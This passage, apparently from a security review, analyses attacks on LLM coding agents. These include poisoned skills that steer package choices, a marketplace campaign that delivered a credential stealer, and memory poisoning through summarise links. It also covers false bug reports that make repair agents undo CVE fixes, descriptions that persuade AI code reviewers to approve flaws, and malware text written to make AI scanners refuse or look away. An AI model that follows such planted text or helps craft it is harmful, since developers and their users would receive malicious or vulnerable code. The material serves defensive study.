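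Instruction files also spread when people copy projects, as happened with the skills that named react-codeshift. The fake requirements that agents wrote into CLAUDE.md in the Context Hub test could have spread the same way. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured copying across all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the AI agent OpenClaw. It found 2,538 groups of near-identical skills, and about a fifth of the groups included copies by different authors.

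Copying can multiply a single bad dependency list. One author put the same 127-line list of Python packages in 40 skills, and those copies accounted for 1,092 of the 1,350 vulnerable versions that Python skills specified exactly. Li and colleagues studied honest mistakes rather than attacks, but their follow-up suggests that a vulnerable version planted by an attacker would also last. Of the vulnerabilities they could recheck, 88.7% were still there six months later. The skills' authors had upgraded or removed the dependency in only 1.7% of cases, although 55% of the affected skills had released an update.

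A planted vulnerable version would also be hard to notice, because many skills already use vulnerable versions. Among the 3,128 skills whose dependency versions the researchers could determine, 49.6% used at least one version with a known CVE. Most of these flaws were hard to exploit through the agent, because its input could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of the affected skills.

### Steering a package choice with a skill

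Liu and colleagues directly tested whether a poisoned skill can make a model recommend a chosen package. Their targeted hallucination rate is the attack success rate when the model is given the skill as context. They separately measured how often each model named any other nonexistent package.

The researchers tested five open models on the four sets of Python prompts from Spracklen and colleagues' study. A language model wrote two of the sets based on popular packages, and the other two came from Stack Overflow questions. In the main test, the prompts related to the web library `requests`, and the target was an invented package name made of a flattering adjective followed by the library's name.

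The researchers compared three ways of editing the skill. In plain insertion, they added an instruction to prefer the target package for web requests, or a command to install it. An automated search tried up to 300 combinations of edits from a fixed menu, such as different explanations and code examples. In their own method, a language model wrote a short passage in the style of a company security rule, and another model scored how fully the answers adopted the package. The system saved the arguments that worked and reused them in later rounds.

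The table gives the success rate for plain insertion, followed by the rate for their optimised edits, as percentages.

| Model | Model-written prompts, all-time popular packages | Model-written prompts, recent packages | Stack Overflow, all time | Stack Overflow, last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.14 → 78.57 | 12.86 → 78.57 | 1.52 → 39.39 | 12.50 → 72.41 |
| Phi-4-mini | 11.69 → 35.06 | 19.44 → 36.36 | 12.50 → 21.43 | 5.00 → 22.00 |
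| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 66.67 → 89.66 | 56.25 → 88.00 | 27.27 → 31.82 | 15.38 → 59.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 61.29 → 93.55 | 62.86 → 94.29 | 21.74 → 52.17 | 9.52 → 53.85 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 87.50 → 100.00 | 81.08 → 97.30 | 27.59 → 62.07 | 16.67 → 63.50 |

Optimisation made a large difference for Llama-3.1-8B, whose rate on the first set rose from 7.14% to 78.57%. The rise from 87.5% to 100% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is less informative because it could be due to chance. Its published rates on that set are all multiples of 1/32, so the test probably had 32 requests, and the improvement came from only four answers.

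Success was lower on the Stack Overflow questions, which are probably closer to what developers ask, but the optimised edits still worked for between 21% and 72% of requests. In Liu and colleagues' tables, their method beat the automated search in 17 of 20 comparisons, tied in one and lost in two, although they state that it won in every setting. For Phi-4-mini on recent Stack Overflow questions, the search reached 32% and the optimised edits 22%.

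The models that rarely invented package names were the easiest to steer. With a clean skill, the Qwen models named a non-existent package in at most 3.7% of answers, while Phi-4-mini did so in up to 32.37% but was the hardest to steer. The attack depends on how readily a model follows instructions, so a low rate of accidental inventions doesn't show that a model is safe.

The choice of name mattered mainly for plain insertion. When the target was a misspelling of the package name `requests`, plain insertion succeeded at most 14% of the time, apparently because the models corrected the spelling. The optimised edits raised the rate to between 61% and 100%. They also worked with a meaningless string of letters, which the two larger Qwen models recommended 97% and 100% of the time. Targets based on the numerical library `numpy` and the web framework `django` gave similar results, with 100% success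 on the same two models.

### Other models and longer files

An attacker can optimise a skill on one model and use it against another. Skills that Liu and colleagues optimised on one Qwen model often succeeded more than 80% of the time on the others. Success rates were lower on Phi-4-mini, but even a skill optimised on that model succeeded only about 35% of the time. The edits also worked on requests that the researchers hadn't used in the optimisation. An attacker could therefore prepare a skill on a free model without knowing the victim's requests, but the experiment doesn't show that the skill would work on a commercial model.

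Longer skills generally weakened the attack, probably because the planted passage made up a smaller part of what the model read. Going from a short skill to a medium one cut the success rate from 93.55% to 58.06% on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and from 78.57% to 57.14% on Llama-3.1-8B. On the largest model, the rate stayed at 100% with the medium skill and fell only to 93.75% with the long one.

All five models are small by current standards and date from 2024 or early 2025. The success rate rose with model size in the Qwen family, but that trend may not hold for commercial models. In the Context Hub test, Anthropic's largest model was the only one that never wrote the fake dependency into the code. Liu and colleagues also examined only the models' answers and did not install any packages. An agent that searched the registry before installing might have noticed something odd, or it might have found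 the attacker's package there and taken its presence as confirmation.

### How well the edits hide

Liu and colleagues present the attack as stealthy, but they didn't require stealth in the runs that produced the main results. Their scoring system can reward text that looks legitimate and reads naturally, and it has a veto that gives the lowest score to any passage that openly names the target package. For the main runs, they set the stealth and fluency weights to zero and disabled the veto to find out how far the models could be manipulated.

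A separate test shows that the attack depends on the package's name. Lightly disguised names still worked well, and partial hints worked moderately. Removing the name or reducing it to initials lowered the success rate to 0% on every model, as expected, because the model has no other way to identify the name the attacker invented. So the attack can hide the reason for recommending the package, but the name has to be recoverable from the text.

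That still leaves room for an attack that few people would notice. Many honest skills name preferred libraries, and a reviewer would have to look up the package to find out that it was new or unknown. The researchers didn't ask people to review the skills. They ran one poisoned skill for each of the five models through eight scanner configurations, with these results:

| Scanner | How it works | Result for the five skills |
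|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Static rules and data-flow analysis | Missed all five |
| SkillRisk | Static rules | Missed all five |
| SkillCheck (Repello AI) | Static rules | Rated all five low risk |
| Snyk Agent Red Teaming | Language model or agent | Detected all five |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with GPT-4.1 | Static rules and a language model | Missed all five |
| SkillCheck (Mondoo) | Static rules and a trained classifier | Missed all five |
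| SkillProbe | Several cooperating agents | Missed all five |
| SandyClaw | Runs the skill in a sandbox, with GPT-4.1 as an analyst | Detected all five |

Static scanners look for things like stolen passwords, hidden commands and suspicious web addresses. A sentence that recommends a library contains none of these, which would explain why the scanners missed the skills even though nothing in the main runs discouraged naming the package openly. The two scanners that detected the skills are harder to assess because Liu and colleagues report no results for clean skills. A scanner that flagged every skill with a package recommendation would also have scored five out of five. The researchers could weaken both detections by adapting the attack to them, but the adapted attack succeeded somewhat less often.

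### A marketplace attack that redirected installs

A July 2026 campaign used the same basic idea against real users. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how an attacker copied the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. The copy included Paperclip's own skills, which appeared on the marketplace skills.sh by July 5. The skills were still harmless, so they could gain installs and a reputation.

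On July 11, the attacker added a poisoned setup guide. In it, the attacker described their copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and told agents not to use the real npm package. The guide also contained a command that downloaded and ran a program for stealing passwords and keys. When Zenity Labs ran the skills in a test environment, the attacker's server delivered that program.

The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. They directed the agent to the setup guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, and some skills referred to others that contained the guide. Someone who read only one SKILL.md could have found nothing harmful. Reviewing the July 5 version would have helped only if the user had also pinned the skill to it.

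The same attacker put two malicious packages on PyPI that month. Security researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second within one hour, but the skills stayed available for three weeks and appeared in the marketplace's list of trending skills. The difference suggests that attackers face less scrutiny in skill marketplaces than in package registries, although one campaign is a small sample.

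By August 2, the marketplace displayed more than 1.7 million installs for this family of skills. One user can install several skills, and each more than once, so this isn't a count of people. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many victims there were. Vercel, which operates skills.sh, and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of the report. Copies may remain in other projects and on users' machines.

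TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that the researchers found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of empty packages that reserved names for future attacks. An attacker can promote one of these packages in a skill while the package is still empty and a malware scanner has nothing to find.

### A skill that sells recommendations

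Some malicious skills influence advice for profit without installing anything. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the marketplace's scanners hadn't blocked. One, money-radar, claimed to compare banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges.

The money-radar skill contained instructions for the agent to download a list of about 60 financial products each time it used the skill. The list included referral links that could earn the publisher a commission, and the instructions required the agent always to use them. The publisher could change the list, and therefore the agent's advice, at any time without updating the skill.

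A skill that fetched a list of "approved" software packages would work the same way. The publisher could list only legitimate packages during review and later replace one with a malicious package. The skill itself wouldn't contain the malicious package's name, which gets around the limit that Liu and colleagues found when they removed the name. The agent's connection to the publisher's server would still be visible. Unit 42 didn't report a case involving packages.

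Two of the other skills on ClawHub used a simpler method. Each listed a "prerequisite" that the agent supposedly had to complete before the skill would work, and following the instructions for it installed a password stealer. More than 300 skills in an earlier campaign had the same structure. An agent or user who expects software to have dependencies has little reason to question such a step.

### How common malicious skills are

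The share of malicious skills varies greatly between studies. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two community marketplaces in January 2026. They flagged 4,287 as suspicious, ran those in a sandbox with fake passwords as bait, and reviewed the 762 that triggered a warning. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total.

*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 627 confirmed malicious skills among 66,157 ClawHub skills in April, or 0.95%. It also cites an earlier audit by Koi Security, which found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%.

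Bulk uploads have a large effect on these percentages. Two publishers were responsible for 552 of the 627 skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed, and the other 75 amount to about 0.11% of the collection. One attacker was behind 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues found. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub but counted republished copies separately, and its researchers didn't have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. These shares don't measure a user's chance of installing a malicious skill, which depends on what people download. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that the most popular tenth of skills on ClawHub received 46.93% of all downloads.

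Marketplaces remove malicious skills once someone reports them. All 157 from the January collection are gone, and only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable on ClawHub by July 15. Yet attackers keep adding more. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported another large group, which may overlap with the earlier counts.

Most of the cases in these studies involve theft or running malware, and none of the studies gives a separate count of skills that steer package choices. Liu, Chen and colleagues searched for 14 patterns, such as reading password files, downloading scripts and overriding the user's instructions. None of the patterns specifically covers biased library recommendations, so their sandbox study could easily have missed a skill whose only harmful content was a package name.

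Parts that look routine separately can also cause harm together. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a skill for editing presentations requires a backup after each edit, and the backup script sends the file to an outside server. A scanner has to connect the instruction with the script to detect the theft. A skill that recommends a malicious package is even harder to assess, because the harmful code isn't in the skill.

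Legitimate skills also contain many instructions that resemble attacks. Li and colleagues estimate that 910 skills on ClawHub have a risky installation instruction in SKILL.md, such as a command that downloads a script and runs it immediately. Only about 40 have one in an installation script, so a scanner that checks just those scripts would miss most of the risky instructions. Xiong and Zhang found that the marketplace's three automated scanners gave conflicting results for 23,702 of 61,990 skills (38%). Users have little other information for judging a skill, since 77.86% of skills had no stars or comments.

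### Instructions planted in memory

A note planted in an assistant's memory can influence advice long after the user has forgotten the page it came from. In February 2026, Microsoft described companies trying to plant such notes to promote themselves, and called the practice AI recommendation poisoning.

The companies put the instruction in a link, often behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the user's own assistant with a request already filled in, to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. If the assistant stores this, it may later treat the company's claim as the user's own preference.

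Microsoft reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found over 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. All the senders were real businesses promoting themselves, not criminals. Ready-made tools, including an npm package and website plugins, let any site easily add such a button, so the number of companies using the method may have grown since.

These counts measure attempts. An attack succeeds only if the assistant stores the note and then gives different advice because of it, and Microsoft doesn't report how often either happens. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviours. Its example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on poisoned advice is hypothetical.

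None of the published prompts promotes a software package, but in one, a security company asked assistants to remember it as an authority on security topics. An assistant that followed that request might prefer the company's advice on which library to replace or which version to install. Microsoft also notes that trusted sites may have comment sections, so an assistant that trusts the whole site could give too much weight to a stranger's comment.

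A memory entry spreads less easily than an instruction file because it belongs to one user's account, and copying a project doesn't copy it. But it can affect that user's work across projects, and it doesn't appear in a project's history, so colleagues can't see it in review as they could a new line in CLAUDE.md. Most assistants let users view and delete stored memories, but people who don't know that a link can create one have little reason to look.

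## Attacks on AI scanners, code reviewers and fix tools

A developer may question a library suggested by a coding assistant, but a security tool presents the same suggestion as a fix for a known problem, and rejecting it leaves an alert open. Many of these tools can also write to the repository, and some teams merge their changes without human review. They have good reason to, because slow updates leave known flaws open to attack. *SoK* (2026), a survey of what language models can do in vulnerability research, advises operators to merge automatic dependency updates once the tests pass.

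In the attacks in this section, an unmodified tool reads text that an outsider wrote and acts on it. An attacker who instead alters a scanner's code, or publishes a malicious release of it, can run their own program with the scanner's permissions and doesn't need to manipulate a model. Checksums and signed releases help against that kind of tampering, but not against the attacks covered here, because the tool is genuine.

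| Tool | What an outsider can write | What the tool produces | What the attacker gains | Where a person still looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency scanner or update bot | Proposed advisories, release notes, package pages | A new version or a replacement package | A malicious package or vulnerable version in the project | At the pull request, unless the team merges updates automatically |
| Program-repair agent | Bug reports and comments | A patch | Insecure code, or the removal of a security fix | When choosing which reports to repair, and at the patch |
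| AI code reviewer | The code, description and comments of a pull request | Comments and a verdict | Approval of insecure code | Before the merge, with the AI's verdict in view |
| AI malware scanner | Everything in a package | A verdict | More time before anyone removes the package | Mostly at packages that the scanner has flagged |

### Upgrade advice without an attacker

AI upgrade advice contains many errors even when nobody has tampered with it. *From Guesswork to Grounded*, by the software security company Sonatype, examined GPT-5's upgrade recommendations for 36,870 dependencies from Maven Central, npm, PyPI and NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET. The model had no live registry or vulnerability data. Digital Today dates the recommendations to June through August 2025. In 10,235 cases, or 27.76%, GPT-5 recommended a version that didn't exist. The rate varied strongly with the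 model's stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Non-existent versions | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,359 | 23 | 1.69 |
| Medium | 23,463 | 4,504 | 19.20 |
| Low | 12,048 | 5,708 | 47.38 |

Only 23 of the 10,235 invented versions were recommended with high confidence, although Sonatype writes that ungrounded AI makes dangerous mistakes with high confidence. A tool could catch all 10,235 by looking up each recommended version in the registry, as ordinary update bots do, so the 27.76% rate of invented versions applies to a model used without that check.

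Real but bad versions matter more than invented ones, which usually fail to install. GPT-5's advice made 345 components less secure, and it included releases of the packages color and color-string from the same campaign as the malicious debug and chalk updates. That campaign came after the model's training data ended, so GPT-5 had presumably predicted the next version numbers. A predicted version can therefore become dangerous if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and publishes malicious code under that number.

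Newer models do better, but in Sonatype's follow-up of 258,000 recommendations from seven models, the best model without live data still invented about one recommendation in 16, according to SecurityBrief US. Some models made fewer errors by recommending no change more often, but even the most cautious of them left roughly 800 to 900 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities in place. In Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, a small model with live data left 19 fewer critical and 38 fewer high-severity vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6, which costs 71 times as much per token. Sonatype sells such data, so it has an interest in the comparison.

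These figures provide a baseline for judging attacks on upgrade tools, just as the vulnerable versions that Wang and colleagues found in ordinary coding answers provide one for attacks on assistants. Neither study measured how easily someone could steer the advice.

### Bug reports that undo security fixes

A program-repair agent reads a bug report, finds the relevant code and writes a patch. Anyone can file a bug report on most public projects. Przymus, Happe and Cito tested whether false reports could make such an agent damage the project it was repairing (*Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, 2025). They ran SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 on isolated copies of five Python projects: Django, Flask, pip, requests and scikit-learn. An open model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card wrote the 51 reports.

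The reports had several aims. In the attack most similar to a bad upgrade, the model read the code change that had fixed a CVE, then wrote a report claiming that the change broke legitimate uses and suggesting reverting it. The table shows how often each kind of report worked and how many cases each check caught.

| Aim of the report | Reports | Patches that served the attacker | Flagged by the best input filter | Failed the project's tests | Drew a security comment from Copilot |
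|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo the fix for a CVE | 14 | 13 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Add insecure code | 14 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Add code that attacks the test system | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Waste time and computing power | 13 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The researchers' overall success rate of 90% includes the 13 reports that only wasted resources. Of the 38 reports meant to make something less secure, 33 (87%) succeeded.

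The first row matters most for dependencies. For example, if a maintainer merged such a patch into the requests library, the next release would reintroduce an old flaw. The CVE record would still list that release as patched, so software composition analysis wouldn't flag it in the many projects that use the library.

The best filter was o4-mini, a general OpenAI model that the researchers asked to look for anything suspicious. Filters built to detect prompt injection or harmful requests flagged at most 5 of the 51 reports, probably because a complaint about a broken feature resembles neither. The code scanner CodeQL flagged none of the patches. Copilot's results look better than they would be in practice, because only one of its security comments was high-confidence. Many of the others were low-confidence comments that a reviewer has to open, and a person must still decide whether any of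 them justifies rejecting the patch.

Two experienced reviewers found the reports plausible at first glance but thought that a maintainer who investigated them could have blocked most of the attacks. The report in the published Django example, for instance, openly named the CVE whose fix it was meant to remove. But careful reading takes time, and false reports are easy to produce in bulk. Each cost about $0.0003 to write, while running the repair agent cost an average of $0.87, roughly 3,000 times as much.

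Przymus and colleagues ended their experiment at the pull request, so they did not test whether maintainers would have merged the patches. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and newer models may be less likely to comply with a request to remove a security check.

### Workflows that run on issue text

Some projects run an AI agent whenever somebody opens an issue, comments or proposes a change. Maintainers set this up in a workflow file, and the agent runs with the workflow's permissions. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, looked for workflows in which an outsider's text could control what happens next. Their automatic analyser traced the text through 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories and raised 519 alerts. They reviewed the alerts by hand and judged 496 to be exploitable, or 3.7% of all the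 workflows.

In 86.5% of these cases, the attacker could simply write an issue. In 84.5% of cases, a later script used the model's answer as if it were trustworthy, even when the model could not change anything. For instance, a workflow in the repository of OpenAI's Codex gave the issue text to a model, asked it to choose labels, and had a script apply whatever labels came back.

An attacker could change the repository in 78.8% of the cases, though the study counts minor changes, such as changing a label, together with more serious ones. In 61.9%, the affected workflow could run shell commands or other tools, which is potentially much worse. The researchers found this by reading the workflows, not by attacking live projects. Of all 881 workflows in which an outsider's text could reach a sensitive step, 41.1% had an effective guard, usually a rule about who could start the agent. Most of those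 guards came with the reusable AI component, and few projects had added their own.

Daelman's *PromptPwnd* reports that the same weakness affected at least five Fortune 500 companies and Google's own repository for Gemini CLI, which Google patched within four days. The researcher Aonan Guan hijacked Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review and two other agents through pull-request titles, issues and comments, according to VibecodedThis in *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*. All three vendors paid a reward, but none published an advisory, so dependency scanners have no record to match against old versions of these tools.

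One attack of this type, known as Clinejection, led to an unauthorised release on npm. An attacker could use issue text to take control of an AI agent in the repository of the coding assistant Cline, then tamper with stored files that the project's release workflow reused. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) cites Cline's own post-mortem, which dates the release to February 17, 2026. The attack on the agent gave access to the release process and led to a compromise of Cline's own code, but the agent never recommended a bad package to anyone.

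### Persuading a code reviewer

AI reviewers see a pull request's description and comments as well as its code, and the person proposing the change writes all three. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (*When AI Agrees Too Much*, 2026) wrote changes that reversed 33 past security fixes from 20 real projects. They submitted each change to the AI reviewer that the project used (Claude Code or CodeRabbit) in an isolated copy of the repository.

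With a neutral description, the reviewers rejected 29 of the 33 changes. Fixed phrases that claimed expert authorship or correctness didn't help the attacker, and sometimes made the reviewers more suspicious. But a model that wrote arguments specific to each change got 15 approved at the first attempt. When the researchers showed it each rejection and let it revise the description up to ten times, the total rose to 32, including 28 of the 29 rejected with the neutral description. In one of those 28 cases, the description contained a formal-looking proof that the flaw was impossible, and the reviewer rated the change 10 out of 10 for security.

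The attacker can do all this on a private copy, for less than $2 per attempt, and show the project only the final version. The real reviewer might still reject it, because its answers vary. When the successful changes were reviewed repeatedly, Claude Code approved them 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%. Including the attack's one failure against CodeRabbit, this implies that an attacker who submitted each change once would succeed about 76% of the time against Claude Code and 62% against CodeRabbit. When the description, commit message and comments were hidden, the reviewer again detected the problem in every case where the attack had made it miss it.

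Isbarov and colleagues ran live workflows in which instructions in pull requests and issues failed against all three Claude models they tested, and against the newest GPT and Gemini models. This is compatible with the results of Alexopoulos and colleagues, because a model can reject instructions from an untrusted source and still accept that source's false explanation. Isbarov and colleagues used prepared instructions, while Alexopoulos and colleagues used false arguments and improved them after each rejection.

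The same instructions worked much better in an instruction file. In one test, a pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw and a CLAUDE.md file that told reviewers to leave that type of code to another team. Claude mentioned the flaw only when the file was absent. The workflow had loaded CLAUDE.md from the unmerged pull request and treated it as the project's own guidance, so the attacker didn't need anyone to accept the file. Two instruction-file attacks, one on the review and one on stored credentials, both succeeded against the same seven of the nine models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both, but with only five runs per attack, a model that never failed could still have a true failure rate as high as 43%.

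In September 2026, GitHub's code search returned about 30,300 workflow files that mentioned Anthropic's reviewing component. The attack applies only to workflows that review outsiders' changes without a maintainer's approval. Taking away the AI reviewer's power to merge doesn't solve the problem, because the person who decides whether to merge still reads a review that omits the flaw.

Comments inside the code can also make AI vulnerability detectors miss flaws. In *ALIBI* (2026), an attacking agent adapted comments to each of four detectors. The comments made each detector miss flaws it would otherwise have found, with a success rate above 90%. The main test covered one type of flaw, in which a program uses a memory address that points to nothing.

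An attacker can also use the reviewer's feedback to revise vulnerable code. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an attacking agent revised a vulnerable change over five rounds of review. In one example, the reviewer objected to a faulty check that let visitors read files outside a permitted folder. The agent repaired the check, and the reviewer ran tests and approved the change, but links inside the folder still led to files outside it.

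The researchers used 159 real vulnerabilities and counted an attack as successful only if a working exploit still ran on the approved code. Against Claude Sonnet 5, revising the code succeeded 2.5 times as often as the best text-based attack, and against GPT-5.5 it succeeded 12.5 times as often. The ratio for GPT-5.5 may be larger partly because text alone rarely worked on it. Hiding descriptions and comments from the reviewer wouldn't stop this attack, because the deception is in code that the reviewer has to read.

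### Packages with text for the malware scanner

Malware authors have started to put messages to AI scanners in their code. The security company Koi found an npm package that imitated a popular code-checking plugin and stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed it. The package, which had almost 17,000 downloads, included a sentence that the program didn't use, written to assure any AI model reading the code that it was legitimate.

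Koi doesn't know whether the sentence ever fooled a scanner. The downloads are poor evidence that it did, because npm left the package up even after a security project correctly identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024. Vulnerability databases also hadn't listed the later versions.

A more recent sample was designed to stop the scanner from giving a verdict. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a package from Shai-Hulud, a family of worms that spread through package registries. The package contained text that resembled a request AI models refuse. If the text triggers a scanner's safety filter, the filter blocks the whole answer, including any warning about the malware. An automated system that treats a missing answer as "nothing found" then lets the package through.

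Cohen gave the file to several models. Claude's filter blocked the analysis however he submitted the file, and Gemini's blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model identified the malware. Blocked models had often begun to describe the suspicious code before the filter deleted their answers. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily help, because the failure comes from the filter and from how the surrounding system handles a refusal.

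This is one sample, and vendors can adjust their filters. Zscaler also lists prompt injection against AI scanners as a feature of Hades, a wave of the same campaign that SC Media says affected 23 package versions on PyPI. The trick works only on systems that depend heavily on an AI model. Conventional checks of a file's contents and behaviour still work, according to the analysis in Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), though they wouldn't catch a poisoned skill that only recommends a package.

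### From a false advisory to a merged change

An advisory normally gives the affected package, the vulnerable versions and the first patched version. A rule-based update bot uses only these fields and moves a project between releases of the same package. A false advisory could make the bot change versions unnecessarily, but not install a different package. An AI agent also reads the advisory's description, where an attacker could recommend a replacement package.

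Models are bad at recognising false advisories from memory. In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 100 CVE numbers that didn't exist. It produced believable advisories for 97 of them, and when the researchers asked whether the numbers were real, it identified none as fake. When they gave it real numbers, 96 of 100 advisories were believable, but 95 bore no relation to the actual flaw. One person made these judgements, and the prompt restricted the model's output to the advisory's fields, which left it little room to express doubt.

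An agent that can search a vulnerability database would notice that an advisory's number is missing from it, but that doesn't help if the database has accepted the false advisory. Missing details don't make an advisory suspicious either, since the US National Vulnerability Database left 65% of open-source CVEs without a severity score, according to Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026).

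Suppose an attacker wants projects that use a popular library, L, to switch to a malicious package, M. The attack could go as follows.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The attacker publishes M with working functions and a good manual | Demonstrated | The PromptMink campaign used bait packages of this kind |
| 2. A vulnerability database accepts a false advisory that L has an unfixable flaw and that M is its replacement | Assumed | Anyone can report a flaw, but curators decide what to publish |
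| 3. A scanner finds L in a project's manifest and raises an alert | Demonstrated | Scanners do this for every advisory that matches |
| 4. The team assigns the alert to an AI agent, which reads the advisory | Demonstrated with genuine advisories | GitHub has offered this since April 2026 |
| 5. The agent believes the advisory and replaces L with M | Assumed | Agents have followed false bug reports and poisoned manuals, but nobody has tested a false advisory |
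| 6. The project's tests pass | Assumed | M would have to behave like L wherever the tests use it |
| 7. An AI reviewer approves the change | Assumed | Reviewers have approved reintroduced flaws, but the studies didn't test a replaced package |
| 8. The team's rules merge the change without a person reading it | Assumed | This depends on the team, and many would require approval for a new package |
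| 9. M's harmful code runs | Demonstrated | Malicious packages regularly do this during installation or use |

No documented attack covers the whole path. The closest examples are the false reports by Przymus and colleagues, which got as far as a pull request, and Clinejection, which reached a registry by another route.

Step 2 is probably the hardest. The attacker could avoid it by making the same claim in an issue on the project's own page, but would have to do this for each project separately. One accepted advisory would raise an alert in every scanned project that lists L. If there were 10,000 such projects and only 1% went through the remaining steps before anyone withdrew the advisory, M would end up in 100 projects.

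After the merge, the scanner would close the alert because L is no longer in the manifest. The fix would look successful to the team, and M would have no advisory until somebody discovered what it does.

The attacker might not need a malicious package. A false advisory could claim that the newest releases of L contain malware, and an agent might then go back to an older one. If that older version had a real flaw, the project would become vulnerable. This attack would be easier to notice if the flaw had a CVE, because the scanner would raise a new alert.

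## How the attack compares with data poisoning and prompt injection

The false advisory works only if an agent accepts the claim that the attacker's package replaces a library the project already uses. An attacker could also put the same claim in a model's training data, a page that a search component indexes, or an instruction file, but the attacks differ in most practical respects.

| | Training data | Retrieved document | Instruction file |
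|---|---|---|---|
| Who can plant it | Anyone who can publish a page, if the model's developer collects and keeps it | Anyone with an account on a site that the search component indexes | Someone who publishes a skill, gets a pull request accepted, or owns a project that the victim copies |
| When it takes effect | When a model trained on the data comes out, often months later | Once the search component indexes the page | In the next session that loads the file |
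| How long it lasts | As long as people use the model, unless later training weakens it | Until someone removes the page or better pages outrank it | Until someone edits the file and every copy of it |
| Whom it reaches | Potentially all users of the model who make a relevant request | Users whose requests retrieve the page | People who work on the project or install the skill |
| What evidence it leaves | Very little in the model, though the original page may still be online | The page, and a record of the retrieval if the tool keeps one | The file, and usually a project history with an author and date |
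| How to remove it | Retrain the model, or block Y outside it | Delete the page and update the index | Delete the sentence from the file and its copies |

Poisoning training data has the widest reach, but adding one sentence would probably achieve nothing, because it competes with every genuine mention of X. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 poisoned documents in their pretraining experiments, even with a trigger. One sentence in an instruction file can be enough, since the agent reads the file in every session.

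An attacker can also get text into training data by taking over an existing page. Some datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers buying domains on such a list and replacing the content. They recommend that the list's publisher include a hash (a fingerprint of the content) for each page, so that anyone downloading the data can detect changes. A hash doesn't help if the false sentence was already on the page when the publisher made the list.

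Removing the sentence doesn't undo its effects, because a project that has adopted Y keeps it in its manifest until somebody takes it out. Removing Y from the registry protects new users whichever route the attacker chose, but the model may go on recommending it. Churilov's models kept recommending names whose malicious packages were already gone, although nobody knows whether poisoning contributed.

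### Where the two comparisons hold

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by what the attacker controls. They call an attack data poisoning if the attacker controls training data, and indirect prompt injection if the attacker controls documents or web pages that the model reads at run time. By that rule, only the sentence in the training data counts as data poisoning.

In practice, poisoning a documentation service is much like data poisoning. The attacker writes the text once, before any victim appears, and it reaches everyone who looks up the affected library. Only the service's maintainers can find and clean the bad entry. The main difference is that deleting the entry works almost immediately, because no model has been trained on it.

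Prompt injection is the better comparison when text that the model reads during a task redirects it. The poisoned Paperclip skills, for example, included an instruction not to use the real npm package. The comparison is weaker when the text contains only a false statement. A model that reads "X has been replaced by Y" and installs Y is still working on the developer's task, but with false information.

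A planted memory arrives as an instruction in a link or document, as in prompt injection, then affects later, unrelated sessions, as in data poisoning. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP has widened its prompt injection category to include instructions that persist in memory.

Slopsquatting is neither data poisoning nor prompt injection, because the attacker changes only the package registry. It most resembles typosquatting, in which attackers register misspelled package names and wait for people to make typing errors. Ye and colleagues point out that malicious packages used to pose a limited risk because ordinary users rarely came across them. When a model repeatedly invents the same package name, it leads users to a malicious package registered under that name. If an agent reads the package's page before installing it, the attacker may also be able to influence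 the agent's context.

### False statements without commands

Vassilev and colleagues compare the mixing of instructions and data in a model's context to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by passing the typed text to the database separately from the command, so it can never run as a command itself.

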